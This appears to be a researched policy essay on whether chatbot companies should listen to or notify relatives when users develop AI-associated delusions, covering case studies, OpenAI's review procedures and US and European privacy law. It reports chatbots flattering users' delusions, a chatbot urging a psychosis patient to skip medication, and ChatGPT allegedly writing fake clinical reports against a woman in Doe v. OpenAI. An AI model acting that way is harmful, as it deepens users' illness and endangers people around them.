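# Should relatives have a role when an AI system detects that a user is losing touch with reality?

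## What reality testing is and how a chatbot company could notice it failing

Reality testing is the ability to check one's beliefs and perceptions against the outside world and correct them. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a woman who hears her name in a crowded station turns round, sees nobody she knows and concludes that she misheard. Since 2025, psychiatrists and journalists have described people whose reality testing failed during weeks or months of heavy chatbot use, often while the chatbot's replies agreed with them. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) can see the conversation, while a parent or partner can often see that the person has stopped sleeping or turning up for work. People disagree about whether either should tell the other what it knows.

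### Delusion, psychosis, insight and capacity

A delusion is a firmly held belief that contrary evidence does not shift and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions from the two main diagnostic manuals: the American DSM-5-TR requires a fixed belief that conflicting evidence does not change, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. A man who thinks his neighbour dislikes him may simply be mistaken, but if he is certain that she signals to the police by the order in which she puts out her bins, and treats even her moving away as proof, he has a delusion.

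Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. A student who hears a voice commenting on her from an empty room, and argues with it, is probably experiencing psychosis. Insight is a person's awareness that such an experience may be a symptom. Someone who tells a friend "I know how this sounds, and I haven't slept, but I think the neighbours are listening" still has a good deal of insight.

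Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be able to choose who visits him on Sunday but unable to weigh up the sale of his house. Because capacity is specific to each decision, a delusion does not remove it altogether. A woman who is sure that her employer reads her thoughts can usually still decide about a dental filling, her rent, or whether her sister should hear about her health. The exception is a decision that the delusion affects. If she believes her sister works for the employer, her refusal to let anyone ring her sister rests on that false belief, and a clinician would want to examine the refusal closely.

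### Failure by degrees

People rarely lose reality testing all at once. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, recalls how her conversations with ChatGPT led her to expect to meet a soulmate named Aven. She had doubts and often asked whether Aven was real, but she kept being told yes. Small waited at a beach and nobody came. About a month later she waited at a bookshop and again nobody came. This time her belief collapsed, although much the same evidence had failed to shift it at the beach.

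Chad Nicholls, whom CBS News also interviewed, spent six months on an idea for a therapeutic chatbot, working until two in the morning, getting up at six and withdrawing from his family. He kept checking too, but he asked ChatGPT "Are you sure this is real?" and had nothing outside the conversation to test the answer against. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that friends and family may offer corrective feedback, whereas a chatbot can keep affirming what the user believes.

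No sharp line separates realistic beliefs from delusional ones. Fears about technology range from realistic worries about privacy to outright paranoia, according to research reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, a study of court decisions. A person can also lose reality testing on only one subject, and still do the accounts and remember birthdays while being immovable about, say, a supposed discovery in physics. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that some writers have therefore applied the old word "monomania" to chatbot cases. Such cases are harder for a provider to notice because most of what the person types will look ordinary.

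### What is known about AI-associated delusions

AI-associated delusions are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Au Yeung and colleagues find three themes across the reported cases: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a belief that the AI returns the user's romantic love. Most cases began with everyday use and developed gradually.

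In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through a web form. Users sent 95 of them, and other people, mostly close relatives and partners, sent 90. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts. Of those, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, 58 grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory beliefs. In about half of the 102, the chatbot had validated the belief. The accounts are unverified and come from people who set out to report harm, so they can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

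In that study, accounts by other people mentioned loss of insight more often than users' own accounts did, by 38 percentage points, and isolation more often by 54 points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may be unable to recognise what is happening to them, or that relatives may write in only about the worst cases. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, but if it is the first, relatives have information that no questionnaire for users will collect.

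*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, draws on interviews with nine people who believed they had been through such an episode. The researchers found them through an online community for people with that experience and spoke to each for 60 to 90 minutes. By April 2026 the study had fifteen participants, but the findings come from the first nine. Participants had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or long joint work on ambitious theories. The chatbot validated them so much that it sometimes became an intellectual authority, and several came to think it was sentient. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Participants also described lost nights, lost money and strained relationships. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot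 Interactions* (2026), adds that participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including family, which suggests that a call from a worried mother may not be enough to settle the matter. However, these participants later recognised what had happened and sought out others like them, and people who never reached that point may differ.

### Cause or aggravation

The main dispute is whether chatbots produce delusions or only feed them. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic, convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe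 from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time. Østergaard thinks the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

But one case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and first manic episodes are common in the twenties. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and the same may be true of heavy chatbot use. Sarma accepts that a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner, but thinks it unlikely to cause one in a person with no underlying vulnerability.

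Augustin, Pollak and Morrin reviewed the literature in *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) and concluded that no reported case had established causation. They draw on a typology of four roles for the chatbot: catalyst (new symptoms in a healthy person), amplifier (worse symptoms in someone already ill), coauthor (help in building a harmful story) and object (a delusion about the AI). Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center sorted 28 patients from their records by the chatbot's role. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of cases, an object in 21% and only rarely a catalyst, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

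On balance, this suggests that chatbots aggravate psychosis rather than cause it, though 28 patients at one hospital, rated on a scale that nobody has validated clinically, are limited evidence. The answer matters less for the role of relatives than it would in a lawsuit, because someone who was going to fall ill anyway still needs somebody to notice. Of the Vanderbilt patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, which suggests that many had no psychiatrist monitoring them when it began.

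Many clinicians avoid the popular name "AI psychosis", partly because it implies an answer to this dispute. It is not a diagnosis in either manual. Au Yeung and colleagues see some benefits in making it one, since doctors would ask about chatbots more routinely and researchers could agree on what to count. However, most reported cases show delusions with few hallucinations and little disordered speech, and existing diagnoses such as ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder may already cover some of them. The public also uses the label for mania and emotional dependence. Providers therefore have no agreed criteria for detecting "AI psychosis".

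### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI has published a fairly full account of its procedure, focused mostly on violence. First, software scans conversations using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists, and automatically flags those that may need human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation, or across several.

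The quickest response is automated. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to a user who seems to be in distress by calming the exchange, showing a local crisis line and encouraging the user to contact a professional or a trusted loved one.

Next, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss it, find a breach of the rules, or refer it for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

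What happens after review may stay between the company and the user. OpenAI can warn users, limit their accounts or ban them, and users can appeal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would soon be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and that the company might pause an account where this happens repeatedly.

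The company may also contact someone else. It may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, in rare cases of possible acute distress. It may notify an adult's Trusted Contact about a serious self-harm concern, using a feature introduced in May 2026 (*ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表*). It goes to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It did so more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that this figure came with no baseline. At least under the August 2025 policy in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

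Violence, self-harm or a teenager's distress can trigger these routes, but delusions alone do not. If an adult is losing touch with reality but isn't threatening to harm themselves or anyone else, these published rules would change the chatbot's reply and perhaps nothing more.

### What the provider cannot see

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the treatment of a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe, during long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot's provider would have had the chat log, including the replies that encouraged her, but not her medical history, which showed a 36-hour stretch without sleep while on call, a prescription stimulant, earlier depression and anxiety, and no previous psychosis.

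A chatbot company can see that a user is typing at four in the morning, but not whether he slept that afternoon. It doesn't know about his medication, his psychiatric history, any weapons in the home or who else lives there unless he mentions them. It also usually can't tell whether his suspicion about a real person is true. Psychiatrists fill such gaps with collateral information, meaning what they learn about a patient from someone else, usually a relative.

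A provider could do something similar. A report from a relative gives the provider information, while a notice to a relative reveals something about the user. A company can accept a report without revealing anything, even whether the person has an account. In practice, reports and notices are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* invites outside reports of content that breaks its rules and promises to tell the reporter, "as appropriate", whether the company took action. If the user's mother made the report, that reply would be a small notice to a relative.

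Four views of what the provider should do run through the debate:

- It should tell nobody outside the conversation, and put its effort into better replies and pointers to help.
- It should listen to relatives and act on what they report, but tell them nothing.
- It should notify only a contact whom the user chose in advance.
- It may tell a relative without the user's consent when the danger is serious.

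In an invented case, a 34-year-old man who has slept little for ten nights tells a chatbot that his brother has bugged his flat. He makes no threat. His mother has noticed that he has stopped going to work. The provider has his messages and the times he sent them. It does not know whether he has been ill before or has stopped taking a medicine, and it cannot rule out that his brother did bug the flat. His mother could probably answer most of these questions, but she may not know that he suspects his brother.

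## The view that nobody outside the conversation should be told

On this view, the company holding the sleepless man's messages should improve what its chatbot says to him and do nothing more. It should not ring his mother even to ask how he is, because she would learn something from the question itself. The main arguments come from lawyers and civil-liberties groups writing about police and governments, and some of these arguments apply to relatives better than others do.

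### Strange beliefs

An adult may believe that the dead send messages, that nobody ever landed on the moon or that a chatbot is conscious, and still be able to decide who should hear about her health. A company that wanted to tell someone without her consent would need grounds, beyond the beliefs themselves, for thinking that she could not understand or weigh that particular decision.

Suppose a woman of forty leaves her parents' church and tells a chatbot that God now speaks to her through the weather. Her new congregation might find the remark ordinary, in which case it may not be a delusion, but her parents might find it alarming. A notice from the company would look to them like an expert opinion that their daughter's faith is an illness, even though no clinician has met her.

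Silence is harder to defend when the belief is about the relative, as it would be if the sleepless man thought his mother was helping his brother. A psychiatrist could ask him why he doesn't want her told, and ask again after he had slept. A reviewer at a chatbot company has only what the man typed. Defenders of silence can therefore accept that delusions cause some refusals and still deny that a company can tell which ones.

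Autonomy is also a weaker reason for silence once a belief leads to danger. Respect for autonomy is a clearer reason to let a man believe he no longer needs food than to let him starve. Sometimes it is a reason to tell a relative. A woman who has had one manic episode may want her sister to be told about the next, in which case ringing the sister would respect her wishes.

### Reading everyone's conversations

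To notify the relatives of a few people, a company has to look for signs of delusion in everybody's conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, compares what people tell chatbots to a handwritten diary. It argues that people would be warier of using chatbots to learn, express themselves or look for help if those conversations were not kept private. EFF was arguing that police should need a warrant to obtain the conversations, and it did not discuss relatives. But one of its examples of a sensitive prompt is "how to escape an abusive relationship", and the person who typed that may have more to fear from a partner than from the police.

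The objection to scanning is weaker than it first seems, because OpenAI already scans for violence and self-harm. Users were angry when they learned of this in August 2025, Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. A promise never to contact relatives would leave that scanning in place. Looking for delusions would widen the scanning a good deal, though, because they lack the fairly definite target that threats provide. The software would have to examine conversations about religion, politics, grief and amateur physics, and then store a guess about the user's mental health.

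A disclosure is also hard to undo. If a chatbot wrongly offers a crisis line to a novelist, she loses a few seconds. If the company wrongly tells her husband that she may be psychotic, it can apologise to them both and he may still watch her for months. Even when the company is right, people may spread the news further than it intended. The sleepless man's mother might well tell his brother about the suspicion. The best argument for silence, whatever one thinks of scanning, is probably that a mistaken disclosure does more harm than a mistaken offer of help.

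Chat logs already turn up in places users did not expect, including court. A Washington Post review of public records, carried by the Daily Herald, found a dozen cases over two years that cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, police or an opposing party had found the transcript on the user's device. A notice to a spouse would create another document that a lawyer might request in a custody dispute.

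### Fragments of language

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in Canada, makes a different argument, about what companies can know. His *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* responds to calls for a legal duty to report users to the police. Those calls followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had flagged months before.

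Canadian law makes doctors report suspected child abuse and banks report suspicious transactions. Diab thinks these duties are a poor model for AI companies, which would have to interpret language and predict behaviour from it. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels, play violent characters and vent about their bosses. Health professionals struggle to identify who is dangerous even when they know a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. A chatbot company would usually have "fragments of language, often detached from the real-world information needed to interpret them".

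Diab thinks a legal duty to report would make this worse, because companies that fear liability would report anything ambiguous. Police would then have to gather the missing context case by case. Diab considers a compromise in which companies report to an independent body of threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence agency. That would reduce over-reporting, but the assessors would still have incomplete information, and companies would still have to scan and interpret private conversations continuously.

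Diab does not argue for complete silence. He prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with police and mental-health experts. He cites OpenAI's March 2026 promises to Canada's AI minister, which included a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, outside help in refining how the company reviews high-risk cases, and a second look at old ones.

These objections apply only partly to relatives. A reviewer who can't tell a real plan from a plot outline will also have trouble telling a delusion from fiction. But the sleepless man's mother probably knows whether he writes thrillers and whether he has been ill before, so she could supply in a minute the context that the police would spend days collecting. Diab's point about missing context is therefore as much a reason to hear from her as to leave her alone. The pressure to over-report comes from a legal duty. A company that was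 allowed but not required to contact relatives would feel less of that pressure, though a lawsuit over its silence could change that.

### Would people confide less?

Diab and EFF both expect people to tell chatbots less if someone might pass on what they say. The nearest large body of evidence comes from American psychotherapy. In 1976, California's Tarasoff ruling gave therapists a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Most states then adopted some version of this duty, but in different years and with different strengths. Griffin Edwards, an economist, used those differences to estimate the laws' effect on the murder rate.

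*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) sorted the states into those that required therapists to warn, those that only permitted it, and those with no such law. It used death-certificate data from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, controlling for national changes in crime, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending and suicide rates. Mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. The journal version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), gives the same percentage, which is about 0.4 more homicides a year per 100,000 people, or about 20 a year in a state of five million.

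Several checks support the result. The effect was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as one would expect, since the duty applies only where the therapist can identify the victim. The laws did not predict manslaughter, and they predicted car theft, larceny and robbery about as often as chance would. If states had been reacting to a rise in killing, a law still two years away might have predicted current homicides, but it did not.

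There are still good reasons for caution about Edwards's finding. Many of the laws date from the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up murder in some cities and not others, and Edwards had only patchy measures of crack use. The effect is also very large for a rule about therapists. Edwards cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, that group would have had to commit about 50% more homicides because of the laws, unless much of the increase came from people whom the laws kept out of treatment altogether.

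The study also does not show that patients confided less. Patients might have hidden violent thoughts or avoided therapy, but therapists might equally have turned risky patients away, and Edwards does not try to separate these explanations. If therapists did turn patients away, the equivalent for chatbots would be a company closing troubled users' accounts to protect itself, which a promise of confidentiality would not prevent.

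Surveys of therapists give more direct evidence about whether patients confide less. In a 1978 survey that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought that patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. These are therapists' impressions, and Edwards points out that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

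Laws that permitted a warning but did not require one had no clear effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. People who want companies to be able to tell relatives are mostly asking for this kind of permission, which may affect what people say quite differently from a duty to warn.

It is also uncertain whether chatbot users would behave like patients. A therapist who has to warn people is likely to explain this at the start, whereas few users know what happens to their chats. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) recounts a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that people treat ChatGPT like a therapist although the law gives those conversations no such confidentiality. Even so, Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) reports that more than a tenth of the world's population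 used ChatGPT every week by March 2026, seven months after the anger over police referrals. So scanning and police referrals have not driven users away in large numbers, but they may have changed what people type, which a count of users would not reveal. Someone who already suspects surveillance seems especially likely to go quiet on learning that the chatbot might ring his family.

### What American law allows

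The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law reproduced on FindLaw, forbids companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public from disclosing the contents to anyone, unless an exception applies. In an emergency, a provider may disclose contents if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires it. This exception allows disclosure only "to a governmental entity", and there is no equivalent for relatives. A company covered by the Act could therefore send a suicidal man's messages to the police without asking him, but would need consent to send them to his wife.

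The Act does let a provider give records that are not contents to any private person, though government bodies need an emergency, consent or legal process. Read literally, it would allow a company to tell a mother that her son's account was active at four in the morning, but not what he wrote. A message such as "your son may be having delusions" would be more useful, but it would probably count as contents even if it quoted nothing, because, as Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* notes, the definition covers information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

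It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. In mid-2026 Colorado Lawyer knew of no reported decision that squarely answered the question, though it expected courts to find that the Act does. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn is more confident. She points out that courts have treated traffic between a person and a website as electronic communication for over twenty years, even though there is only a computer at the other end. She also quotes *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026), which argues that a prompt is "contents" even if no second person receives it. A Homeland Security agent also relied on the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the government agrees, but admits that the agent may have reused a template for email. Speakers at a 2026 privacy conference, summarised by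 Perkins Coie, also thought the Act probably applied, but accepted that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

A California murder case raises further doubt about whether the Act covers chatbot companies. In a 2024 opinion on the California Courts website, an appeal court held that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. The same might be true of a chatbot company that trains its models on conversations. EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) warned that the ruling would let providers hand users' messages to other companies whenever they liked, and EFF later urged the California Supreme Court to overrule it. If courts followed the appeal court's reasoning, the Act would no longer stop a chatbot company from ringing a user's mother or from selling the conversation.

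The consent exception also leaves some room for argument. It applies when either the sender or an intended recipient consents, and a company could claim to be the intended recipient of whatever people type to its chatbot. Asking the user for consent is more dependable.

### What European law allows

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports a similar conclusion on different grounds. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten conditions applies. One condition is explicit consent, and another is that the use protects someone's "vital interests", but only where the person the data describes is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent".

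In *Vital interests*, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says an organisation can't use this condition for health data if the person is capable of consenting, even if they refuse. In its example, an employee falls unconscious after an allergic reaction and his employer gives the ambulance crew his health information. The sleepless man is awake and typing, so the company could ask him whether it may contact his mother. If he said no, it would have to show that he lacked the capacity to decide, which is hard to do from a chat log.

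Thomas Helbing, a data-protection lawyer in Munich, reads "vital" slightly more broadly than the ICO does. He writes in *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)* that a serious threat to health can be enough, even without an immediate danger to life. But he says the danger must be concrete, and that a company cannot rely on the provision for anything it does routinely, because it exists for individual emergencies. A standing programme of notifying relatives would almost certainly count as routine.

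The same rules may apply to the flag itself. ICO's *Special category data* says that the regulator's guidance no longer focuses on how certain an inference is when deciding whether it counts as sensitive data. A tentative guess that a user is delusional could therefore be health data, in which case the company would need an Article 9 condition before telling anyone. National laws can supply other such conditions, for example substantial public interest, so the GDPR does not rule out every notice without consent. British law also recognises safeguarding as a reason for using personal data, but ICO guidance says that health information still needs an Article 9 condition as well.

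### What the chatbot would do instead

OpenAI's August 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police came close to this view. OpenAI cited "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". The Stored Communications Act would have allowed it to tell the police, because the Act's emergency exception covers danger to any person, including the user. OpenAI was already considering a feature that would contact someone the user had chosen, and since launching Trusted Contact it no longer keeps every such concern between itself and the user.

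The same post describes what a company can do without telling anyone else. ChatGPT already pointed suicidal users to crisis lines and suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI also planned to make the chatbot better at bringing people back to reality. Its example was a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and asked curious questions. After the planned update, it would explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest before he did anything else.

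OpenAI was also exploring one-click messages to friends or family, with suggested wording. For the sleepless man, the message could say that he hasn't been sleeping and would like some company. OpenAI would tell his mother nothing, so she would learn only what he chose to tell her. Of the measures in the post, this one seems to come closest to providing what relatives can offer while leaving the decision to him.

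Better replies seem possible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, then its main model, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than the older GPT-4o. But it also admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. Most of the known delusions developed gradually over weeks of heavy use, so the safeguards were least reliable for the people who most needed them. Models have changed a lot since then, and anyone who wants companies to rely on replies alone should ask for tests on conversations that run for weeks.

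### The person who sees nothing wrong

All of this advice depends on the user being willing to take it. A man who is certain that he has uncovered a surveillance plot has no reason to ring a crisis line, and he may decide that the chatbot is part of the plot. That may be why, in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, users mentioned loss of insight much less often than other people did.

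Opponents of telling anyone can reasonably reply that a person can accept advice to sleep without accepting that he is ill. Insight also tends to fade gradually, which gives a chatbot chances to help before it is gone. Micky Small kept asking ChatGPT about her soulmate, and a truthful answer would have made a phone call to her family unnecessary. Telling relatives does not restore insight, since participants in the Stanford study had rejected their families' concerns.

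This reply works best for people who are still asking. It works much less well for someone who stopped asking weeks ago, lives alone and talks mainly to a chatbot that agrees with him. The company would be relying on the product that reinforced his belief to correct it, and nobody outside the conversation would be able to notice if it failed.

The comparison with therapy does not support complete silence either. Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same kind of confidentiality as therapy. Ryan Calo, a director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, responds in the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that therapists who know someone will get hurt have an obligation to warn, and that the same might be appropriate when a person uses a chatbot in place of a therapist. But Calo was talking about planned violence. A therapist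 would have no duty to warn anyone about a man who believes his brother has bugged his flat but threatens nobody.

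## The view that companies should listen to relatives but tell them nothing

The sleepless man's mother knows that he has stopped going to work, and the company knows that he thinks his brother has bugged his flat. On this view, she should be able to tell the company what she has seen, and the company should use it, for instance by having a reviewer read his recent conversations with her report in mind. The company would tell her nothing in return, not even whether he has an account. Doctors already follow a version of this rule with their patients' families.

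### What relatives can add

A psychiatrist who suspects psychosis usually wants to talk to somebody besides the patient. The patient can describe what the voices tell him, but if he has lost insight, he may not realise that anything is wrong, and so may not mention it. His wife may be able to say that he slept normally until March, emptied a savings account in April and has not taken his tablets since. She also knows what he is usually like, which matters because a man who has always talked fast and started a new business every year isn't necessarily ill when he starts another.

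The American Psychiatric Association's 2020 guideline on schizophrenia describes family and friends as valuable sources of information about a patient's history, symptoms and behaviour. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends that staff treating psychosis agree with patients and carers as early as possible on how they will share information.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review by Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), concludes that patients rarely tell clinicians about their chatbot use. It describes an American survey from November 2025 in which 63.3% of the people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. These users were more likely than their peers to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so many of them probably had a chance to mention it. However, those who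 told nobody hadn't told their parents either, so a relative may notice the lost sleep without knowing that a chatbot is involved.

Relatives also get things wrong. In *Assessment of Adult Psychopathology* (2005), Thomas Achenbach and colleagues pooled studies that compared adults' reports of their own problems with reports by people who knew them. The average correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.68 for substance use but only 0.43 for inward problems such as anxiety and low mood, and about the same for outward problems such as aggression. The figures don't show which report was right when the two disagreed.

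People close to someone with AI-associated delusions may notice a change without knowing what is causing it. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a New York man who spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. In *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, a man who goes by Dex told Harrison Dupré that his wife had begun speaking and writing in what seemed like a foreign language, and he had no idea why. He later discovered that she had been communicating with what she took to be spirits inside ChatGPT.

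### A chatbot called Noah

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. A first-episode psychosis clinic prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, and his parents supported him while the dose went up. After six weeks he had improved only a little, and his parents reported that he was becoming secretive and avoidant. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

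A peer-support worker won the patient's trust and found out what the chatbot was telling him. The patient called it Noah and described it as "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about his medication, Noah repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The psychiatrists thought this had probably contributed to his poor response, although his lack of insight might also have played a part.

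The clinic switched him to a long-acting injection after he and his parents agreed. He and the staff also wrote a safety plan: he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and get most of his support from a group that met in person. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and began to complain that Noah had misled him. His recovery closely followed his injections, so the case can't show how much the changes to his chatbot use helped.

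Nobody in this case had all the information. The company behind Noah had the son's messages about skipping doses, but unless he had mentioned it, the company would not have known that a clinic was treating him for psychosis or that the treatment was failing. His parents knew both. If they had been able to tell the company, it might have acted some weeks earlier to stop Noah from arguing against the medication, without revealing anything their son had typed.

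### Why listening is different from answering

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American health privacy law, restricts what a clinician may disclose. A clinician may tell a relative who is involved in a patient's care whatever is relevant to that involvement if the patient agrees, has a chance to object and doesn't, or can reasonably be assumed not to mind. If the patient is absent or incapacitated, the clinician may decide whether disclosure is in the patient's best interests. A separate provision lets the clinician tell anyone, including a relative, who is reasonably able to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the patient or someone else.

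According to the US health department's guidance on mental health information, HIPAA does not prevent clinicians from hearing a family's concerns and taking them into account. If a patient with a serious mental illness has stopped taking his medication, the guidance says that before telling his family, the clinician has to consider whether he objects, whether he has the capacity to object and how dangerous the situation is. None of these conditions applies to listening, so if his family noticed first, they could ring the clinician.

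The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, similarly tells them not to refuse to listen to a relative on the grounds of confidentiality. It adds two cautions that matter for chatbots. The patient may see the conversation as a breach of trust, particularly if he has asked the doctor not to listen to that person. The doctor should also warn the relative that the patient may have to know what she said, for example if it affects his treatment.

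HIPAA binds clinicians, insurers and their contractors but generally does not cover a company that offers a chatbot to the public, so it is a model here that OpenAI does not have to follow. The Stored Communications Act, which may well cover chatbot companies, limits what they disclose about their users' messages but does not stop them from reading a letter from a user's relative.

European law is stricter. A company that writes down "her son has stopped taking his antipsychotic" is processing his health data and needs a legal ground to do so, even if it never tells anyone. The GDPR also requires an organisation that gets personal data from someone else to inform the person concerned, normally within a month, and to say where the data came from. There are exceptions, including when telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of collecting the data. But a company in Paris or London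 could not safely promise the mother that her son would never find out she had written.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026, a woman using the pseudonym Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the conduct of her former boyfriend, a ChatGPT user she had reported to the company. She was not a relative, and by the time she wrote to OpenAI she regarded him as her stalker. The events described below are allegations from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), written by her lawyers. They acknowledge that she had no direct access to his chat logs and relied on documents and emails he had sent her, his descriptions of the conversations, and changes in his behaviour.

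The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT allegedly called it a "remarkable breakthrough" and interpreted helicopters near his home as surveillance. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He answered that he had never met anyone qualified to give an opinion on his work, and that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". ChatGPT also allegedly wrote dozens of reports, styled as clinical assessments, that portrayed Doe as dishonest and abusive. He sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

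On about 28 August OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored the account and apologised for deactivating it incorrectly. He then emailed the company to demand his paid subscription back, and one of his messages linked to one of the reports about Doe. According to her lawyers, OpenAI treated this as a routine login problem. He replied that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them. Her lawyers say OpenAI restored his full subscription and put no safeguards in place.

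On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI's support and safety addresses. She gave the man's name and email address and said he had been using ChatGPT to harass her for seven months. She also warned that the authoritative-sounding documents ChatGPT produced were reinforcing his delusions, and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing what she had sent. Doe alleges that she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks the man left her threatening voicemails and sent her and her family a message, encoded using ChatGPT, that she took as a death threat. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

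If this is accurate, Doe's notice contained information that OpenAI could not easily have found itself. A reviewer of the man's account could have seen that ChatGPT wrote a psychological report about a named woman, but not that he had sent it to her family and business contacts. The notice also made his interest in sleep apnoea seem more worrying, because it described delusions that were affecting another person.

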